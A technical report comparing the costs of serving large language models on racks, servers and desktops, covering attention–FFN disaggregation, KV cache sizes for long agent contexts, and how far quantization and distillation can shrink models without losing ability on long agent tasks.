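Small differences in these results deserve little weight. SemiAnalysis warns that it counts chips differently for disaggregated and ordinary set-ups, so the costs of the two are not strictly comparable. The prices assume a very large buyer, and many of the values are interpolated between runs.

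SemiAnalysis also tested V4 Pro with automated agents by replaying real coding sessions, in which the context grows with every turn. The GB300 rack was about four times cheaper than the B300 server at 90 tokens per second and 1.5 times cheaper at 220, and the server was never cheaper at the speeds listed. In the July overview, no machine had reached 200 in this test, which shows how quickly the software was changing. Storing and moving long contexts matters more in this test than in the short ones.

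SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* compares machines on the same kind of sessions at 50 tokens per second. In that comparison, V4 Pro is cheapest to run on B200 servers and costs about 54% more on the GB300 rack. This is hard to reconcile with the newer result, because the rack appears to cost more at 50 tokens per second than at 90. The comparison probably includes older runs. Kimi K3, which is too large for one B200 server, is 63% cheaper to run on the GB300 rack than on B200 servers. It costs about as much on B300 servers as on B200 servers, even though it fits on one B300 server.

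A small server can even be the fastest GPU machine for a single user. TileRT is a program that prepares a model's whole decode stage in advance as one continuous job, instead of launching thousands of small ones. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that one eight-chip B200 server with TileRT generated 340 tokens per second when running GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter Chinese model. The best earlier result was 181, on a GB300 rack. TileRT could handle only one request at a time, so the cost per token was high, but Xiaomi and Z.ai already sell fast versions of their models that use TileRT.

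### Separating attention from the experts

Operators can also split the decode stage itself. Each layer of an MoE model has an attention part, which reads the user's KV cache, and an expert part, which consists of feed-forward networks (FFNs) and stores no per-user data. Attention–FFN disaggregation (AFD) puts these parts on different chips. The attention chips hold no expert weights, so they have more room for caches, and the expert chips receive tokens from many attention chips at once. If AFD worked well enough, it would favour larger installations.

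Earlier studies disagreed about whether AFD helps. MegaScale-Infer's reported throughput was up to 1.9 times that of ordinary serving, but it ran on older hardware and was compared with set-ups that spread the experts over few chips. A later theoretical study found AFD faster in only 7 of 36 cases. Fu and colleagues built their own system, FastAFD, and tested it on a GB200 NVL72 rack.

FastAFD divides each attention chip's batch into two halves. While the expert chips process one half, the attention chips work on the other, and then they swap. The overall speedup is

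*speedup = batch gain × overlap gain × r ÷ (r + 1)*

The batch gain comes from the extra room for caches, and the overlap gain from doing both parts of the work at once. The last factor accounts for the chips reserved for experts, and r in that factor is the number of four-chip attention units for each expert unit. In the best case tested, one expert unit served 11 attention units, and the two gains together made each attention chip 1.28 times as productive as a chip in the ordinary set-up. Multiplying by the last factor, 11/12, gives an overall speedup of 1.17.

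Fu and colleagues compared FastAFD with wide expert parallelism on three open models stored at 8 bits. For each model and prompt length, they tried spreading the experts over 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 chips and used the best width as the baseline. The table gives the baseline's decode speed in tokens per second per GPU for prompts of about 8,000 tokens.

| Chips sharing the experts | MiniMax-M2.5 (229 billion parameters) | Qwen3 (235 billion) | Qwen3.5 (397 billion) |
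|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,563 | 1,859 | 2,382 |
| 8 | 1,942 | 2,173 | 4,188 |
| 16 | 2,251 | 2,389 | 5,037 |
| 32 | 2,317 | 2,310 | 5,095 |
| 64 | 2,029 | 2,073 | 4,895 |

The best width was 16 or 32 chips, never 64, in all nine combinations of model and prompt length. This is probably because most of each chip's memory is already free at 16. Going from 16 chips to 64 reduces Qwen3's weights from about 15 GB per chip to about 4 GB. That frees only about 11 GB of the chip's 192 GB, while every exchange involves four times as many chips.

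Spreading a model over the best number of chips, rather than eight, raised throughput per chip by only 6 to 23%. Larger models would probably gain more, because the models tested are much smaller than V4 Pro or K3, whose experts would take up more of the memory on eight chips. The tests ran as many requests at once as the chips could hold, which left each user in the FastAFD tests with roughly 15 to 35 tokens per second. The R1 test also found little benefit from a rack at such speeds.

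FastAFD's throughput was 0.99 to 1.17 times that of the baseline at its best width. Qwen3, which has large experts, gained 6 to 17%, while MiniMax-M2.5 gained at most 2%. Qwen3.5 gained 16% with short prompts and nothing with prompts of 16,000 tokens. Fu and colleagues call the choice "a provisioning decision, not an architectural win". FastAFD was 1.3 to 2.4 times as fast as a baseline that used only four chips, so a weak baseline may explain much of the benefit that earlier work reported.

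Speculative decoding, which is common in production, made the most efficient groups smaller because checking several draft tokens per request gives every expert more work, even in a narrow group. The best width for ordinary serving fell to 8 or 16 chips. FastAFD was 1.02 to 1.13 times as fast, and its best set-ups used 12 to 36 chips, down from 24 to 72.

AFD could matter more if the experts run on specialised hardware. Nvidia plans to pair its Vera Rubin NVL72 racks with Groq 3 LPX accelerators, which keep weights in very fast on-chip memory. Fu and colleagues estimate that moving the experts to such chips and using speculative decoding could make each GPU up to 2.48 times as productive as under wide expert parallelism.

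That figure comes from a model of an ideal case, in which the experts' work takes no time. It also counts only the GPUs and not the cost of the LPX chips, so it isn't an estimate of money saved. Even so, if the real gain is large, the cheapest way to run an MoE model would require a rack plus special hardware, which few small operators would buy.

### How large an efficient installation has to be

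The savings in these tests come from using tens of chips together. The R1 runs used between 24 and 44 chips on the rack, and Fu and colleagues found no benefit beyond 32 chips for ordinary serving. Patel and colleagues put the price of a GB200 NVL72 rack at about $3.3 million. Its successor, the GB300 rack, draws about 150 kilowatts, judging from SemiAnalysis's figures for tokens per megawatt. That is too much for an ordinary office, but a 20-megawatt data centre could supply about 130 such racks.

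A company would find it harder to keep a rack busy than to find room for it. In the R1 run at 91 tokens per second, 44 chips processed about 340,000 tokens per second, or 29 billion per day. A company with 10,000 employees, each using a million tokens a day in prompts and answers, would need about a third of that. Demand also falls at night and at weekends. A provider with customers in many time zones can keep its machines busier than a single company.

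A provider that has filled one efficient group of chips can add more, but nothing in these tests suggests that the hundredth group makes tokens cheaper than the first. The largest campuses must be that large for other reasons, none of which implies that a single copy of a model needs a campus. Meeting total demand takes many copies of each model, and a site with a large power supply can hold many of them. Training also needs such sites, and the owner can use the same chips for inference. A campus owner may also pay less for chips and electricity.

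Small operators pay more per token. For V4 Pro, a single B300 server handling 23 requests cost 3.8 times as much per token as a busy rack at the same speed. With one request, the server cost $1.16 per million tokens, about 17 times the busy rack's lowest price in that comparison, although it generated tokens 2.6 times as fast. These figures assume that a large cloud company owns the server and pays $2.26 per chip-hour. Someone renting the server at $4 per chip-hour would pay about $2.05 per million tokens in the one-request case.

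A company that sells tokens could not survive if its costs were 17 times its competitors'. But a private user who needs ten million tokens would pay about $20 at the rental price.

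## Adding the memory that long contexts need

Most of the tests so far used prompts of about 8,000 tokens or fewer. A coding agent may send well over 100,000 tokens with each request, and the machine must store a record of every token in the KV cache. In older models, the cache could take up more memory than the weights. Newer designs have made it hundreds of times smaller, so whether a long context needs bigger hardware depends heavily on the model and on how many people are using it.

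### The cache formula

In each attention layer, the model stores a key and a value for every earlier token. It compares new tokens with the key to judge how relevant the earlier token is, and the value holds the information to pass on. Each layer has several key-value heads, which store their own keys and values. For standard attention, the formula is:

*cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens*

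DeepSeek's first large model, V1, is an open-weight dense model from 2023 with 67 billion parameters. It has 95 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 95 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 389,120 bytes. DeepSeek designed V1 for contexts of only about 4,000 tokens, so the table shows what the same design would need for longer contexts.

| Tokens per user | Cache for one user | Cache for 100 users |
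|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 3.1 GB | 311 GB |
| 128,000 | 50 GB | 5 TB |
| 1 million | 389 GB | 39 TB |

V1's weights take up 134 GB at 16 bits each. The caches take up more than that once they hold about 344,000 tokens in total, whether those belong to one user or to a hundred users with 3,440 each. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits lowers that threshold to 86,000 tokens, unless the operator also quantizes the cache. The caches for a hundred users with a million tokens each would fill almost two GB300 racks.

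Long contexts also reduce the benefit of batching, because users share the weights but not the caches. With 8,000 tokens of context each, a hundred V1 users batched together require reading about 4.5 GB per token written, while a single user requires 137 GB, about 31 times as much. With 128,000 tokens each, the figures are 51 GB and 184 GB, a ratio of only 3.6. So with this older kind of attention, serving many people with long contexts requires a large installation, but it loses much of its cost advantage over a small one.

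### Designs that shrink the cache

V1's cache is already an eighth of the size it would be with the original form of attention. V1 has 64 query heads, which look up information in the cache. In the original form, each head has its own set of keys and values. V1 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share a set, so its 64 heads need only 8 sets.

DeepSeek's later latent attention stores one short compressed vector per token in each layer, which the model can use to reconstruct the keys and values for all heads. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) gives the calculation for R1. Each layer stores 512 numbers per token plus 64 for the token's position, so 61 layers at one byte per number need (512 + 64) × 61 = 35,136 bytes per token. That is an eleventh of V1's figure, although a factor of two in the reduction comes from using one byte per number instead of two.

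Sparse attention reduces memory reads and computation. A small component called the indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the model reads only the cache entries with the best scores. This does not reduce storage on its own, because the next token may need different entries. *DeepSeek-V4* combines sparse attention with compression, so that one entry covers several tokens. At a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 10% of the cache and 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor, V3.2, needs.

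DeepSeek went further in September 2026 with V4.1-Flash, which accepts up to a million tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), many of its layers reuse an earlier layer's cache, and the main cache entries use 4-bit numbers. The cache that grows with the text takes up 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than V1's. Each layer also keeps a detailed record of the most recent tokens, but its size doesn't grow with the text. The table repeats the V1 example for the growing cache.

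| Tokens per user | Cache for one user | Cache for 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 7 MB | 0.7 GB |
| 128,000 | 114 MB | 11 GB |
| 1 million | 0.9 GB | 89 GB |

V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in Engram, a memory module that it reads from sparingly. Together they take up 374 GB at 4 bits each. The growing cache would take up more memory than the parameters only beyond about 420 million tokens, or 420 users who each fill the whole context. The caches of a hundred such users would fit in less than a third of one B300 chip's memory.

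DeepSeek reports that the 4-bit cache reduces quality only slightly and that V4.1-Flash performs better overall than V4-Flash, whose cache is four times as large per token. But V4.1-Flash also has about twice as many parameters in its main network and newer training data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the compression reduced quality.

Linear attention replaces the list of keys and values with a record of fixed size. In its simplest form, the model updates the record S after each token t by

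*S(t) = S(t−1) + v(t) k(t)ᵀ*

where k and v are the token's key and value. The product is a table of numbers that links the two, and the model adds it to the links already in S. To retrieve information, it multiplies S by a query. As SemiAnalysis explains, old and new links blur together as the text grows, which is why linear attention usually does worse at recalling distant details. Kimi K3 uses a refined version that works out what S already returns for a key and corrects it instead of just adding more. SemiAnalysis infers from an earlier Moonshot model that K3 has three linear layers for every layer of full latent attention.

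Even the linear layers, which keep a record of fixed size, need extra storage if users return to earlier text. The record at token 60,000 can't be recovered from the record at token 100,000, so the operator has to save copies along the way. vLLM saves a copy every 32,000 tokens and another at the end of each prompt.

### Why agents make the problem larger

An agent works in many short steps, and in each one it reads a file, runs a test or edits some code, adds the result to its context and calls the model again with the whole history. SemiAnalysis built the agent test in InferenceX from recordings of its own staff's sessions with coding agents (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). The median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, a ratio of about 320 to 1.

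Almost all of that input was already processed in earlier steps. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* gives the example of a request late in a session, for which the machine reads 234,900 tokens from the cache, prefills 1,600 new ones and writes 390. Without the cache, it would have to prefill all 236,500 input tokens, about 148 times as many, and do so again at the next step.

The operator therefore wants to keep the cache while the agent runs a test. The median pause in the recorded sessions was 3.84 seconds, but about a tenth of the pauses lasted more than a minute, perhaps because the agent was waiting for a person. During each pause, the cache occupies memory that another user's request could use.

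Agents also start subagents, which work on part of a task with a fresh context. About 44% of the 393 sessions in the published test had at least one, and each subagent needs its own cache for a few minutes. Memory use therefore comes in bursts, and one person running several subagents loads the machine much as several users would.

SemiAnalysis's employees are heavy users, so an ordinary programmer's sessions may well be shorter. But long inputs, short outputs and repeated context follow from how agents work, so other companies' agents should show them too.

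### Keeping caches in ordinary memory and on disk

When the fast memory on the chips is full, an operator can move caches to the server's ordinary memory, and from there to disk. In one test, Quilici and colleagues report, reloading a 32,000-token cache from ordinary memory took about 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds. For a short prompt, the transfer might not be worthwhile.

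In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, a B300 server handling 384 sessions held about 43 million tokens of cache in fast memory, and 91% of the input tokens were already there when a request needed them. A B200 server, which has two-thirds as much memory, held 22 million tokens for 196 sessions. For that server, 73% of the input tokens were already in fast memory and nearly 20% were in ordinary memory.

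SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to the B300's larger memory. But both servers held about 112,000 tokens per session, so memory per session can't be the whole explanation. The larger total memory may help because bursts from subagents are less likely to fill it.

Ordinary memory can only partly substitute for fast memory. Most software also copies everything in the fast cache to ordinary memory, so ordinary memory adds little unless it is 1.5 to 3 times as large as the cache. SemiAnalysis found that H200 servers could run V4 Pro at a competitive cost with a few sessions, but with many sessions they relied so heavily on ordinary memory that delays became unreasonably long.

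A large provider can also pool the stores of many servers. Mooncake, the system behind Moonshot's Kimi service, makes every cache in the pool available to every server. A session can then continue on whichever machine is free, and its cache can survive a server failure. Customers who use the same agent product probably send the same instructions and tool descriptions at the start of each request, so the provider can compute that part once and reuse it for all of them. The InferenceX test does not measure the benefit of this reuse, because it adds a unique marker to each session so that no two sessions can share a cache.

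Pooling takes considerable effort to get right. Quilici and colleagues describe a test of MiniMax M3, an open model in the 400-billion-parameter class, in which four GB200 chips each kept a private quarter of the cache. Requests often went to a chip that didn't hold the part they needed, so only 28.8% of the input came from the cache, although 96% could have. The machine recomputed the rest. Someone running one session on one machine avoids this problem.

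### Tests of hardware for long contexts

The GB300 reads memory at the same speed as the GB200 but has 288 GB instead of 192 GB, so comparing them is a useful test of how much extra memory helps. LMSYS ran R1 on both with inputs of 128,000 tokens and outputs of 8,000. It set aside 75% of each chip's memory for weights and caches, and the weights took up about 40 GB of that.

| | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
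| Memory left for caches, per chip | 104 GB | 176 GB |
| Requests that fit, per chip | 24 | 40 |
| Requests used in practice, per chip | 20 | 36 |
| Highest tokens per second, per chip | 147.9 | 226.2 |

The GB300 has 1.5 times the GB200's memory and 1.7 times the room for caches, because the weights take up the same amount of memory on both. Its throughput was 1.53 times as high, or 1.33 times with multi-token prediction. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* puts the GB300's hourly cost 20% above the GB200's, so these results imply savings of about 22% and 10% per token. The GB300 also does 4-bit arithmetic and attention calculations faster, but LMSYS attributes its higher peak throughput mainly to memory.

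That favours chips with more memory, but a B300 server has the same 288 GB per chip as the rack. The agent tests compare the server and the rack more directly. For V4 Pro, as the previous section showed, the rack was up to about four times cheaper. For Qwen3.5, a smaller model that uses linear attention in many of its layers, SemiAnalysis measured a cost at 200 tokens per second of $0.014 per million tokens on the rack and $0.019 on the server.

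Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* is another benchmark that replays coding sessions of more than 100,000 tokens. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026), a blog post about its results, reports that GB300 racks support 61,354 simultaneous agents per megawatt and B300 servers support 21,053. The post attributes the difference to the rack's fast links, which let all 72 chips share caches. These figures are second-hand, but their ratio of 2.9 is in line with the V4 Pro results.

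A long context doesn't guarantee that the rack is cheaper. One exception is MiniMax M3, for which Quilici and colleagues found that B200 and B300 servers processed more tokens per dollar than the racks did. They attribute this to the software that directs requests, whose workload grows with the number and length of stored contexts, and to the lack of well-tuned programs for spreading this model over many chips. They expect the racks to improve.

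Google is designing for long contexts too. According to Shivam's *AI in 2026*, it announced the TPU 8i Max, a chip for workloads with large context windows, in November 2026. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* says the chip will have twice the computing power, on-chip memory and memory bandwidth of the TPU 8i, but doesn't give the capacity of its main memory, which determines how many caches fit. The trade site StorageReview says the TPU 8i has 288 GB, the same as a B300, and that up to 1,152 TPU 8i chips can work as one system.

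Google Cloud lists the new chip as "coming soon", so there are no independent tests yet. The announcement is good evidence that Google expects heavy demand for long contexts in data centres, but it is little help in comparing the cost of long contexts there with their cost on a single server.

### What one patient user needs

A provider serving hundreds of long sessions has strong reasons to use a large installation. It needs room for all the caches, spare capacity for bursts, and a shared store so that it doesn't recompute the same text. A person working alone needs only one cache, or a handful if they run subagents.

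Long contexts add little to the minimum hardware that recent models need. One of LMSYS's requests to R1, with 136,000 tokens in the cache, takes up about 4.8 GB, compared with about 336 GB for R1's weights at 4 bits. A full million-token context for V4.1-Flash adds less than 1 GB to 374 GB of weights. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* includes a set-up that serves V4 Pro with its full context on eight GB200 chips, without moving any of the cache to ordinary memory.

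Time is likely to be the tighter limit on a desktop. Prefill takes about two operations per active parameter for each new token, so a rough minimum is:

*prefill time = 2 × active parameters × new tokens ÷ operations per second*

This leaves out the attention calculation, which grows with the length of the text. The next table assumes a desktop that sustains 50 trillion operations per second and has enough memory for either model. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per token during prefill, half as many as during decode, because most of the prompt skips the upper half of the model's layers.

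| New tokens to prefill | V4 Pro (49 billion active) | V4.1-Flash (8 billion active) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 (next step, cache kept) | 3 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 142,000 (median agent request, no cache) | 4.6 minutes | 45 seconds |
| 1 million (full context, no cache) | 33 minutes | 5.3 minutes |

LMSYS's GB300 system needed 8.6 seconds to prefill 128,000 tokens for R1. The desktop is therefore much slower when the text is new. Once the cache is in memory, decode takes longer than prefill. As calculated earlier, V4 Pro can generate at most 26 tokens per second on a machine that reads 1,000 GB per second, so a 444-token answer takes at least 17 seconds, compared with 3 seconds of prefill for the next step.

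So the long wait comes only once per session if the user keeps the cache. With V4.1-Flash, an ordinary disk could store hundreds of full-length sessions. Large new files and subagents with fresh contexts would still cause delays.

Someone who can wait until tomorrow for an answer can tolerate these delays, but a company whose staff share the same desktop could not. At 4.6 minutes each, prefill alone for about 310 new V4 Pro sessions of median length would take a whole day.

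## Testing how far a model can be shrunk

The delays calculated above for a patient desktop user assume that the model fits in the desktop's memory. If it doesn't, it has to be made smaller. The main methods are quantization and distillation. A third, expert pruning, deletes some of an MoE model's experts. A shrunk model can do almost as well as the original on short tests and still fail at long tasks, so short tests alone are not enough to establish that compression has preserved the model's abilities.

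### Rounding with a shared scale

Quantization software divides the weights into groups. It stores one scale for each group and a small whole number for each weight. Multiplying the two gives roughly the original weight. With 4 bits, the whole number can run from −7 to 7. If the largest weight in a group is 0.70, the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10, and a weight of −0.42 is stored as −4, which converts back to −0.40. The table shows a group of six weights after rounding.

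| Original weight | 4 bits (scale 0.10) | Three values (scale 0.42) | 4 bits if the first weight were 7.00 (scale 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 7.00 |
| −0.42 | −0.40 | −0.42 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0 |
| −0.26 | −0.30 | −0.42 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.08 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |

At 4 bits, no weight is off by more than 0.04. With only three values, 0.70 and 0.31 become the same number. In the last column, one outlying weight of 7.00 causes errors by stretching the scale so much that the other five round to zero.

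With smaller groups, each outlier affects fewer weights, but each group needs its own scale. A 16-bit scale shared by 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight, and one shared by 16 weights adds a whole bit. Another remedy is a random rotation, which reversibly mixes the weights so that each outlier is spread over many of them.

Better rounding can reduce the error only slightly further. Rotated weights closely follow a bell curve, and for such weights the smallest possible average squared error at *b* bits is 4⁻ᵇ of their variance, or 0.063 at 2 bits. Each bit removed makes the squared error about four times as large. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) notes that the best practical codes already reach 0.069 at 2 bits. Most further improvement must therefore come from choosing which parts of the model get more bits, and from further training.

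### Quantizing after training or during it

Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model, using sample text to find which rounding errors do the most harm. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can try it. In quantization-aware training, the developer rounds the weights during training, so the model learns weights that still work when rounded. This usually gives better results at low precision, but it requires training hardware and data that most users lack.

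Developers of large open models increasingly shrink them before release. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come with 4-bit experts, as did the open models OpenAI released in August 2025. Newer Nvidia chips calculate directly in 4-bit formats, so a model trained for those formats is cheaper to serve.

Outsiders then have less to gain from shrinking a model further. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes at 16 bits per weight, so storing it at 1.76 bits makes it nine times smaller. Kimi K3's files already average about 4.49 bits per weight, so storing K3 at 1.76 bits would make it only about 2.5 times smaller, or roughly 620 GB.

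### Quality at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

On reasoning tests, quality usually holds at 8 and 4 bits and becomes unreliable at 3. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that mild quantization largely preserved both accuracy and the length of the models' reasoning. At 3 bits, a common method called AWQ cut accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 85.6% to 47.0%, while another method, GPTQ, cut it to 71.6%.

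The 3-bit AWQ model also generated 4.5 times as many tokens before answering, an average of 23,400 instead of 5,200. For a desktop user, this could cancel the time saved by reading smaller weights.

Shrinking harms larger models less. A 14-billion-parameter model lost only 4 points on average with 3-bit AWQ. At 2 bits, according to *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 often got stuck in loops or ran out of tokens, while the 32-billion version had only mild problems. The damage shows more on hard problems than on easy ones. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that scores on general tests usually changed little, but scores on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, fell much further. Even at 4 bits, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored much lower on AIME.

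Long agent tasks are harder still. DeepSWE is a set of 113 programming tasks that average about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes each, with a median context of 92,000 tokens. Kim compared versions of Qwen3.8-27B on DeepSWE and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. He ran the NariQ versions himself and used published results from Unsloth, a company that makes quantized models, for the rest. The percentages are relative to the 16-bit original in the same test.

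| Version | Average bits per weight | DeepSWE tasks solved, relative to original | Terminal-Bench score, relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth | 4.16 | 90% | 94% |
| Unsloth | 3.80 | 93% | 96% |
| GSQ-RCO | 3.50 | 88% | 93% |
| GSQ-RCO | 3.00 | 63% | 87% |
| Unsloth | 2.85 | 72% | 90% |
| Unsloth | 2.50 | 54% | 75% |
| Unsloth | 2.27 | 32% | 69% |
| NariQ | 3.00 | 107% | 102% |
| NariQ | 2.50 | 105% | 96% |
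| NariQ | 2.00 | 75% | 84% |

The 3-bit GSQ-RCO version scored 96.9% on AIME, against 97.7% for the original, but it solved only 29 DeepSWE tasks, against the original's 46. Testing on AIME alone would have made it look almost as good as the original.

Small errors can add up to a gap of that size. Suppose the original has a 0.5% chance of a fatal mistake at each step and the compressed version 0.8%. Over 10 steps, the original succeeds 95% of the time and the compressed version 92%. Over 150 steps, those rates fall to 47% and 30%, so the compressed version completes only 64% as many tasks. This is a rough picture, because real agents can notice and repair some mistakes.

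NariQ's better results have more than one cause. At 3 bits, a more efficient code for storing the rounded weights reduced the gap between the compressed model's predictions and the original's by a factor of 3.2 compared with a simpler method. Kim's other changes together reduced it by a further factor of 2.7. One was to tune the rounding on recordings of the original model working as an agent, whereas many methods use short passages from the web. Kim tuned the compressed model to match the original's predictions only on tokens the original had written, not on file contents or tool outputs.

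The evidence that NariQ loses nothing at 2.5 bits is limited. Kim tested his own method on one model, with only one attempt at each DeepSWE task. The DeepSWE score is the average share of new tests passed. The 2.5-bit version scored 1.5 points higher than the original, with a standard error of 3.6 points, so there could still be a true loss of about five points. The files are public, so others can check them.

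Studies of other agents mostly find small losses at 4 bits. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites work by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit quantization reduced performance by 1 to 3% on tool use but 10 to 15% on real-world applications. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant loss for four coding models. With one of the 4-bit methods, the largest model solved 10.7% of problems, down from 13.9%. That is a relative drop of almost a quarter, but the test was too small to show whether it was due to chance.

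The older methods tend to fail abruptly below 3 bits. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested tool use in Polish with three models and recommended never running them below 3 bits for agent work. NariQ suggests a better method can lower the threshold, at least for one model.

A user with a fixed amount of memory should usually pick a larger model with fewer bits per parameter. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits was more accurate, took up less memory and ran faster than a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

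### PrismML's model under 6 GB

PrismML, a company founded by researchers from the California Institute of Technology, released a compressed version of Qwen3.8-27B in September 2026. The company's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* reports that the model is 5.9 GB and keeps 98.2% of the original's performance.

The model's size can be calculated from how its weights are stored. Each weight is −1, 0 or +1, and KIberblick's *Bonsai 2 27B* (2026), an article on a German technology site, explains that every 128 weights share a 16-bit scale. A choice among three values takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and the scale adds 0.125 bits per weight. Storage overhead probably accounts for the rest of PrismML's figure of 1.76 bits per weight. At that figure, 27 billion parameters take up 5.9 GB.

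The 98.2% comes from 20 short or medium-length tests, on which the compressed model averaged 83.9 and the original 85.4, so the compressed model made about a tenth more errors. The agent tests among them were τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, and a test of function calls. PrismML nevertheless wrote that the model preserved much of the original's performance on long tasks.

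Two months later, PrismML published much worse figures for the same model in *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*, which announced an improved version of the same size.

| Test | September version | November version | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (short programs) | 83.8 | 83.0 | 87.6 |
| τ³-bench (customer service) | 69.1 | 73.9 | 72.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 60.8 | 75.6 | 80.6 |
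| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 52.8 | 60.1 | 70.8 |
| AppWorld (tasks across several apps) | 51.2 | 90.5 | 93.2 |
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 0 | 27.0 | 30.1 |

The September version kept 96% of the original's score on short programs but solved no DeepSWE tasks. The size claim was right, but by PrismML's own evidence, "near-lossless" was wrong for long agent work.

The November version is much better and uses no more memory. It beats the original on τ³-bench. But PrismML trained it further on using tools and recovering from failed steps. This makes the two harder to compare, because the original might also have improved with such training.

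There is little independent evidence. KIberblick's *Bonsai 2.5 bringt Coding-Agenten auf den Laptop* (2026) reported on 26 November that nobody had yet repeated the measurements. One user gave both versions eight long agent tasks. Each version solved five, but the newer one took 29% less time. Another user asked the newer version for a simple loan calculator and got an unusable result.

PrismML's baseline also differs from other people's. The company measured 30.1% on DeepSWE for the original model, while Unsloth's figure works out at about 40% with the same agent software. Bonsai 2.5 scored 27.0%, which is 90% of PrismML's baseline and 67% of Unsloth's. On Terminal-Bench, PrismML's baseline is higher, so there is no sign that the company deliberately chose a weak comparison. Kim's 2-bit version, at 6.8 GB, kept 75% of the original's score on DeepSWE. A 27-billion-parameter model at about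 2 bits probably keeps between two-thirds and nine-tenths of its ability on such tasks.

The smallest file also needs special software. KIberblick lists the November version at 5.99 GB with PrismML's modified copy of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, and at 7.67 GB with unmodified llama.cpp.

PrismML has not shown that its method works on the largest models. None of the language models it lists has more than 27 billion parameters. Larger models generally tolerate rounding better, which is a reason for optimism, but K3 has already been compressed once.

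### Training a small model on a large one's outputs

In distillation, a developer has a large model, the teacher, answer many questions, then trains a smaller model, the student, to produce the same text. This requires only the teacher's output, so someone with paid access to a closed model can attempt it without the weights. The leading providers' terms forbid training competing models this way.

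A developer who holds the teacher's weights can also copy its probabilities. If *p* is the teacher's probability for each possible next token and *q* the student's, training reduces

*loss = average over tokens of Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)*

Suppose the teacher gives two words probabilities of 80% and 20% and the student gives each 50%. The loss is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.19, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The teacher's written text would show only which word it picked, not the probabilities. NariQ uses the same formula, with the original model as teacher and the compressed one as student.

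DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration in January 2025. It trained six open dense models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. The table shows percentage scores from DeepSeek's R1 paper for R1 and four of those six models.

| Model | Total parameters | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
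| Student based on Llama | 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student based on Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student based on Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student based on Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student kept 91% of R1's AIME score with a twentieth of R1's total parameters. When DeepSeek trained the same base model by trial and error, without a teacher, it scored only 47.0% on AIME. The student needs much less memory than R1 but nearly as much computation, because R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token and the student, a dense model, uses all 32 billion of its own.

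The best small models of 2026 go further. *Small coding models on Terminal-Bench 2* (2026), a personal page that tracks published scores, lists 59.3% for Qwen3.6-27B and 52.5% for Qwen3.5-397B, a previous-generation model with about fifteen times as many parameters. Alibaba used larger models to teach many of the smaller ones in its 2025 Qwen3 family. It is hard to tell from scores how much of the newer models' progress comes from distillation and how much from better data and trial-and-error training.

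### Skills that transfer and skills that don't

Skill at mathematics and writing short programs transfers well from a large teacher model to a smaller one. The teacher's worked solutions show each step, and developers can discard examples with wrong answers before training. A procedure that solves many problems may also take up little space in the smaller model.

Facts are different because each one takes up its own space in a model. Li found that scores on obscure facts rise 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, a 27-billion-parameter model should score about 28 points below one with 1.6 trillion, however good its teacher model. Extreme quantization should hurt factual knowledge too. If a parameter can hold 2 to 4 bits of knowledge at full precision, one stored in 1.76 bits must hold less. In PrismML's September results, the knowledge and reasoning score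 fell 2.7 points, more than any other text category, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

A search engine or a downloaded encyclopedia can fill some of the gap, but it helps less when the user doesn't know what to look up or the information was never published.

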